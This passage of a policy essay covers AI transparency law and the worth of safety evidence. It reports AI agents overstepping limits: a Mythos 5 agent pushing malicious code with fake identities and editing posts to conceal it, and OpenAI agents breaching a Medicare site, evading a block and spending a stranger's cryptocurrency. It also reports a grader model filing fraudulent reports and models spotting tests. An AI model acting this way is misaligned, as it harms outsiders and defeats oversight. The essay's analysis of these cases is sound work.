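Under the EU Act, a provider cannot refuse to give the Commission a document because it contains trade secrets. Article 78 requires the officials who receive the document to keep it confidential, including any source code in it, to store it securely, and to delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion reduces the danger of a leak, but it could make it harder to check an old safety claim after an accident. The public sees much less. Companies that sign the Code of Practice publish summaries of their frameworks and model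 reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The FRONTIER Act, as Representative Obernolte introduced it, looks stronger than SB 53. It requires a developer that redacts a publication under the bill's transparency section to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, so at least one official could read a bad test result that the company withheld from the public.

The annual audit clause in the same section seems to work differently. A large developer has 30 days to publish a redacted version of its audit report and send "a copy of the redacted report" to the Under Secretary, the US attorney general and any state attorneys general who have signed up to receive it. If the Under Secretary or the US attorney general asks for access, the developer must provide the report "redacted consistent with" the general rule. The developer must keep an unredacted copy while the model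 is deployed and for five years afterward, but the audit clause does not require it to show that copy to the government.

One way to reconcile these clauses is to treat the published audit report like any other publication. The developer would then send the redacted version under the audit clause and the full version under the general rule. A good argument for this reading is that the developer can obey both clauses. But the Under Secretary would gain nothing from a right to request the redacted report, because he or she would already have the full one.

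A developer could instead argue that the specific clause on audits overrides the general rule. The bill's wording on assessments by independent verification organisations (IVOs) offers some support for this argument. There, the drafters expressly gave the Under Secretary and the attorney general access to the "unredacted assessment report and supporting materials", but they did not use the word "unredacted" in the clause on audits.

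The first reading seems better insofar as audits are meant to inform the government, but a court could reasonably choose the second. That choice would matter little for the largest developers, since the Under Secretary also receives their IVO reports directly. It would matter more for middle-tier developers, which face no other regular outside review. If an auditor found that one of them had skipped a promised test, the company might redact the test's name as part of its "risk-prevention mechanisms", one of the permitted grounds. Congress could settle the question by adding one sentence to the bill, or the Under Secretary could try to settle it by rule, since the bill allows rules on redactions.

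Under the bill, the Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general can call for a review of a redaction in an IVO report, and the Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide whether the redaction is proper. The transparency section has no matching procedure, and neither section lets a researcher or journalist ask for a review. Redactions in IVO reports must also be "reasonably necessary", a limit the transparency section leaves out.

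IVO reports and their supporting materials are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. That exemption does not expressly cover the unredacted copies that developers file under the transparency section, but *Argus Leader* would give a developer a good argument for keeping many of them secret too.

### Secrets from competitors and secrets from attackers

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act list trade secrets and public safety together as reasons for redaction, although the two reasons call for different treatment.

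If a competitor learns how a developer cleaned its training data, the developer loses money. A court can estimate the loss, and the secret becomes less valuable as methods change. This is a reason to keep the information from the public for a limited time, but a weak reason to keep it from a regulator that must keep it confidential. The ten-year period in the chemicals law would be far too long for most commercial secrets in AI.

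If a criminal learns a jailbreak that still works, or the exact threshold at which a safety filter blocks a request, other people may get hurt, and compensating the developer would not help those people. Even inside a government, only a few officials should see such details. The FRONTIER Act allows only staff with a specific need to know to read incident reports and summaries on internal use. It also lets a developer that has released a model in confidence for security reasons delay its public report on that model, if it first sends the report to the Under Secretary. Secrecy about a flaw should end when the developer has fixed it, whether that takes a week or several years.

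Some information, such as a model's weights, is sensitive for both reasons, because a rival could sell a stolen copy and an attacker could remove the model's safeguards. Much safety evidence is sensitive for neither reason. Competitors and attackers gain little from learning whether a developer ran a promised test, how many days outside testers had, or whether anybody checked the results. These facts can embarrass a company, but embarrassment is not one of the listed reasons for treating information as sensitive.

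The chemicals law partly dealt with this by naming a category, health and safety studies, that companies could not generally keep secret. An AI law could likewise list facts that developers may not redact on commercial grounds. Test scores would be harder to classify. A terrorist might learn from a published score that one model is unusually good at planning a biological attack, so there would sometimes be a case for showing the score only to the government.

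### When a disclosure duty compels speech

When a law makes a company publish something, American courts treat the law as a regulation of the company's speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards a court might apply.

Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that dictates what someone must say. The government has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to laws governing commercial speech, which they define roughly as speech proposing a sale. Under that standard, the law has to advance a substantial interest directly and go no further than necessary.

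The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised for clients injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive. He promised that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers to disclose this. The standard now lets the government require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements if they are reasonably related to its purpose and not too burdensome.

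Courts disagree about how far *Zauderer* extends beyond misleading advertisements, and they have become more willing to call a fact controversial. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply the standard to notices about abortion. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has since upheld a warning about radiation from mobile phones. But it ruled against cancer warnings for acrylamide, which forms in some cooked foods, and for the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the danger.

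Those two warnings came from Proposition 65, which puts the burden of proof on the business. The Ninth Circuit's approach partly reverses that burden, because the state may be unable to require a warning if the evidence about a danger is inconclusive. Much of the evidence about catastrophic risk from AI is inconclusive, so a law that made developers describe their models as dangerous would probably be vulnerable to a constitutional challenge.

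### Two California laws that asked for opinions

In 2022 California passed a law to protect children online. Before a company offered a new service that children were likely to use, it had to write a report on whether the service could harm them, for example by exposing them to harmful content. It then had to make a plan to reduce the risks. The state's attorney general could ask for the reports but had to keep them confidential.

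NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, sued over a California law that required companies to report on how their online services might harm children. In the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), Judge Milan Smith wrote that the law compelled speech because it made companies "opine on potential harm to children". California argued that nobody outside the government would read the reports, but the court said the First Amendment can still apply. It also objected that the law made companies act as censors, since they could not assess children's exposure to harmful content without deciding what was harmful. The court kept the reporting requirement blocked but sent most of the dispute over the rest of the law back to the lower court.

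Eric Goldman, a law professor who had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision. He argued in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* (2024) that it casts doubt on other laws that require risk assessments, including those on AI.

That goes somewhat too far for catastrophic risk. Reporting whether a company's AI agents can escape their test environment has little to do with deciding what people may read, but a report on whether a model gives useful instructions for making a weapon is closer to what the children's law required, because it concerns the content of the model's answers. The court's first objection could still apply to any duty to write down an opinion about harm, since it did not depend on censorship.

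The same three judges decided a second case 19 days later. A California law required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined six kinds of content, including hate speech, disinformation and foreign political interference, and what they did about each. Penalties could reach $15,000 a day for each violation. A lower court had applied *Zauderer* because companies only had to describe their existing policies.

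In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling. The court accepted that a company's existing policies might be commercial speech, but found that its opinions about those policies, and its reasons for them, were "different in character and kind". Calling the law a transparency measure did not change the result, because the court looked at what companies had to disclose. It worried that if transparency were a sufficient justification, a state could make a company reveal its managers' political affiliations on the theory that some customers would like to know.

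The court applied strict scrutiny and found that the law probably failed. It suggested that a law might require a company to disclose whether it moderated a kind of content without defining it, or to provide a sample of removed posts without explaining the removals. It did not promise that such rules would survive.

### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train generative AI. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there was, and whether it contained copyrighted or personal material. The law has no exemption for small companies. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued shortly before the law took effect.

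According to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI called the disclosures required by the California law "per se takings" of its trade secrets. It also argued that the law compelled speech and favoured some viewpoints over others, because it exempted certain security and military models. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI also considers the law too vague and told the appeals court that even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect.

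On 4 March, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they gave people "information necessary to determine whether they will use" a model (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). He applied intermediate scrutiny because the summaries did not resemble the misleading advertisement in *Zauderer*. He found it too early to say whether the law demanded more than necessary, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later.

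xAI did worse on its property claim. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that the company had not identified its secrets precisely enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field. Mondaq's *When courts become the regulator* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without suing. That makes it harder for xAI to argue that nobody can comply without giving away secrets. xAI has also published a summary, but it names only broad groups of data.

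xAI may have a better argument about timing. The law covers systems released since January 2022, but California did not enact it until September 2024. A developer that chose its data in 2022 had no warning and made no bargain like the one pesticide companies made after 1978. On the other hand, Monsanto won on part of its data because the government had expressly promised to keep it secret, and California never promised AI developers anything of the kind.

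The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. California says the summaries contain facts that help people compare products. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, filed a brief in favour of greater transparency, and argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that such laws can break up the large companies' monopoly on information about their own systems. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remained in force. The court will decide only whether to block the law for now, but its decision may show which standard courts will apply to other AI disclosure laws.

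### Which AI duties are most exposed

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts, connect them to the product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed question. The basic items in SB 53's transparency reports look safe by that measure, since a model's release date and supported languages are plain facts about something the company sells.

Incident reports also look fairly safe, because they mostly describe events and only the government sees them in full. Under *NetChoice*, confidentiality does not guarantee that a reporting duty will survive a challenge, but a court should find it easier to uphold a duty to report that AI agents broke into another company's computers than a duty to predict whether a website might upset a child. Government access to a model may be safer still, because the developer does not have to write anything. An order to run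 a test and send in the scores mainly regulates conduct, although a company could argue that producing the scores is speech.

Published frameworks are more legally vulnerable because they have to explain how a developer decides that a risk is catastrophic, which resembles explaining how a social media company defines hate speech. A state could reply that a framework describes how a company makes its product, that the developer can set its own thresholds, and that catastrophic risk is a less political subject than racism or election fraud. These are good arguments, but they depend on a court accepting that the framework is commercial speech.

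The provision of SB 53 most vulnerable to a constitutional challenge may be the duty to publish a justification for changing a framework. In *X Corp.*, the court distinguished a company's reasons for its policies from the policies themselves. If a court struck down this duty, a developer could drop a test without explaining why, and the public would lose one of the few checks in SB 53.

The FRONTIER Act reduces the problem by having outsiders write the opinions about risk. But it requires the developer to publish a redacted copy of the IVO's report, and a summary of its findings, on the developer's website. A company could object to having to publish criticism it thinks is wrong. Congress could avoid that objection by having the Under Secretary publish the report.

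A compulsory safety case raises the same issue, because it is an opinion about risk. A law that made every developer publish one would be very vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. The risk is lower if developers must instead submit one to a regulator for permission to sell, which is more like the applications that drug and pesticide companies already file. But if only the government can read the safety case, outside scientists have the same problem they had under the old section 14.

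## What the evidence produced so far is worth

By late 2026 regulators had model reports, test results and incident disclosures from many of the leading developers. The value of this material depends on whether it is complete, whether the tests measure the danger they are meant to measure, and whether the results arrive in time to act on them.

### What developers leave out

Researchers publish a yearly index that scores AI developers on how much they disclose about their models. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), found that companies tend to publish the results of tests for abilities and risks but say much less about how they ran the tests. Outsiders played a limited part in the tests and would have trouble repeating them. Companies also disclosed too little about whether their models had already seen the test questions during training. A model that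 has seen them can score well on a test of safe behaviour without behaving safely in other situations.

The researchers scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five ranked near the middle. They attribute this to big companies wanting to avoid a very low rank but having little reason to aim for a high one. Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored above average, but companies that were already open may have been more willing to sign.

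Developers also lack a good format for reporting their tests. *EvalCards* (2025) reviewed four existing ones. Model cards (2019) do not require developers to link each ability they tested to the questions, prompts and scoring method they used, and have no dedicated section for safety tests. FactSheets describe a whole AI service, which may combine several models. A reader comparing two companies' results may therefore be unable to tell whether they tested in the same way.

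Better documentation would not guarantee a better test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes scoring published evaluations on how fully developers document them, warns that companies may present a high score as proof of rigour. A developer that ran a weak test and described it in full would score well. Similarly, under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, a company could submit a dossier that looked complete but rested on poor data.

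A company's incident disclosures can be incomplete because the company hasn't found every incident. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of test runs in which it believed its Claude models could have reached the internet, and it reported three break-ins at other organisations. In August, while gathering material for the evaluator METR, it found records that the search should have included but had missed, and these showed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of roughly 481 million records, which found no others as serious.

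Anthropic's first report left out one of the four incidents it now knows about, though nothing suggests that the company hid it. The wider search is more reassuring, but it relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million records that an initial scan had flagged. Using AI to check AI has its own risks. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an October case in which a model that OpenAI used as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found. Pesticide regulators once had the same problem with fraudulent reports from human laboratory staff.

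### How a test can miss a danger

A test that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, since the testers may have used poor prompts or allowed too little time. Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 100, a tester who runs it 43 times has about a 65% chance of never seeing it. The tester would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

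Developers have no agreed standard for how many test runs to do or how hard to push the model. Brundage and colleagues cite STREAM, a 2025 proposal for reporting chemical and biological tests consistently, but a reporting standard mainly affects what developers write down after testing.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls tests of whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance "nascent", and considers them a much harder scientific problem than finding out what a model can do. A model may recognise that it is in a test and behave better than it would elsewhere. It may also decide that its surroundings are fake and take risks it would otherwise avoid. Test results can therefore understate or overstate how much a model would misbehave in real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for sabotage and confirmed no cases,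 but listed the models' awareness of the test as a limitation.

Toxicologists have an easier job than AI testers. Standard guidelines set details such as the kind of animal, the doses and the length of a study, so different laboratories can repeat an experiment and compare results. Toxicologists often give animals much higher doses of a chemical than people would encounter, which makes hidden effects easier to see. Rats also cannot recognize that they are being tested and change their reaction. The weak point of these studies is that results in rats may not hold for people. AI testers can study the actual product, but they have to guess how it will behave in situations that do not look like a test.

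### The UK institute's test of Mythos 5

In July 2026 AISI accidentally learned how one model behaved outside the limits of a test. It was comparing two "cyber ranges", simulated networks that an AI agent has to break into to find a protected piece of data, using 122 runs across seven models. To measure what the models could do at their best, AISI gave them internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking.

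On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. The agent had created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

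AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The nine Mythos 5 runs are not independent observations, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

AISI is partly to blame. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task. The actions began on 25 July, and nobody noticed for three days because AISI had no system for monitoring the tests as they ran.

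### The October follow-up

AISI then investigated why the model had done it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run in a simulation with no internet connection. On a long task, software periodically replaces the record of the agent's work with a summary so that the agent can continue. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let Mythos 5 carry on or asked it about the situation.

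With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said real people would be hurt.

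A developer that tested Mythos 5 only by asking it questions would have concluded that the model understood the limits. This is a good reason to worry about developers replacing practical trials with cheaper question-and-answer tests, which the state laws would generally allow.

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges and tested eight models on them to see whether the incident was a fluke. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its written reasoning when it did not.

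| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
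| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two scores of 0% should be interpreted differently. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected an attack to be difficult, so it might attack if attacking were easier. Opus 5.5 gave better reasons, but the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether those models had become safer or better at spotting the test. The score for Opus 4.8 may be too low because the model often ran out of room to continue. The score for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because the model usually concluded that its surroundings were fake.

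In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day in October, Anthropic gives the same count of nine runs out of 43 and accepts that the model's actions affected real people and organisations. According to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026), the company described the behaviour as severe overreach and dishonesty. AISI had some reason to blame the model and Anthropic had some reason to blame the test, so their agreement makes the main facts more credible. METR, which has no stake in either, is also to review the transcripts.

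### What the institute still needed from Anthropic

AISI could do this work because the developers gave it unusual access, including to each model's full chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works.

The institute still could not establish the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training had rewarded Mythos 5 so strongly for finishing tasks that it looked for excuses to continue. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers call their evidence indirect because they had neither information about how Anthropic had trained the model nor data from the experiments needed to test their explanation. A regulator would need both to find out whether the next model would have the same fault.

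The chain of thought may also become less useful. The researchers consider it crucial to understanding the incident, but they could not verify that it was accurate. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than before. Developers may therefore have to give testers other kinds of access, such as to the model's internals, just so that testers can learn as much as they do now.

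Developers can also stop providing access. In September Anthropic bypassed AISI for the first time, releasing Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). AISI tested the model for its October report and the result was good, but this was too late to affect the release.

### Evidence that arrives late

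OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. Then, at about 4 or 5 a.m. Australian time on 19 June 2026, it hacked into a different website, which publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information.

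Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the Australian government gave to parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after a review covering billions of training and test runs. It emailed the government on 10 September, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

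News of the breach therefore took about 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI had a record of the breach, 29 between that record and the email, and nine inside the government. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the delay (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). He also said that the company had taken "way too long" to reveal what had happened (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

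A reporting deadline would have solved only part of this. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of discovery, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, Australia would have learned of the breach roughly 26 days sooner, or even earlier if the company had found the breach well before recording it. Australia would still have waited more than seven weeks, while a flaw in its website remained open to anyone else who found it. To shorten that wait, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents more closely.

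The Medicare breach was one of several incidents that came to light late. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents on a page it set up after the Hugging Face attack. Forlini found that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed them until months later. Four were published that week, all from June, and the company had learned of three only in August or September. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after getting around a block. In another, an agent spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

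OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing cases that might never have come to light. It also started a new process for staff to report safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). But a voluntary list cannot show how many cases the company missed or left out. OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents filled a dormant wiki with posts, only after the press reported it.

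The wiki case would have been hard to bring under any existing law. The EU's Code of Practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the posts don't fit cleanly into any of those categories. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune that US transparency laws would not cover such events either.

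### Which remedies would help

Prescribed tests would make results easier to compare, so that a score of 0% would mean roughly the same thing at every company. A regulator could set a minimum number of runs, require testers to switch off safeguards, and make developers explain whether a model did not carry out an attack because it refused or because the attack was too difficult.

The main objection is that fixed tests become outdated, for example because developers train their models on published questions or models learn to recognise familiar set-ups. AISI's own methods also became outdated. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that decision quickly enough.

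A regulator can reduce this problem by fixing the question and testing conditions but varying the scenarios. For example, a law could require developers to measure how often their agents attack outsiders and allow an agency to supply new scenarios each year, some kept secret until the test. AISI used an automated process to create its 100 scenarios and published the results within three months of the incident. Reusing a few old scenarios would let officials compare new models with earlier ones. The agency would need skilled staff, and a model might still recognise the new tests. Tests can also become outdated when developers choose them, since a company can keep using an old test that its models pass.

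An outside assessment can uncover things a company has overlooked, even before the assessors start work. Anthropic discovered its fourth break-in because it was preparing records for METR. But outsiders can be careless too. One outside partner had built all the tests in which the four break-ins happened, and a configuration mistake had connected those tests to the internet. Assessors therefore need access to the developer's work, and their own work needs to be checked.

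Government testers have less reason than a developer or its contractor to play down a bad result. AISI published its first report a week after discovering the attack and included its own mistakes. The incident also shows that testing can be dangerous, because a government test exposed real programmers to fake identities and malicious code. AISI is now tightening its control of internet access and adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run. A law that required many more tests should also require everyone who runs them to take similar precautions.

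Penalties for misleading reports would discourage a company from leaving out a bad result it already has. They would give it no reason to look harder for problems. They also would have done little about the first 54 days of the Medicare case, when OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach.

A legislature could count the reporting deadline from when a company with reasonable monitoring would have noticed the incident. Courts would have to decide what monitoring is reasonable, which would be difficult in a field that changes this quickly. One possible benchmark is OpenAI's practice, since the company now says it monitors all its reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluation runs for misaligned behaviour.
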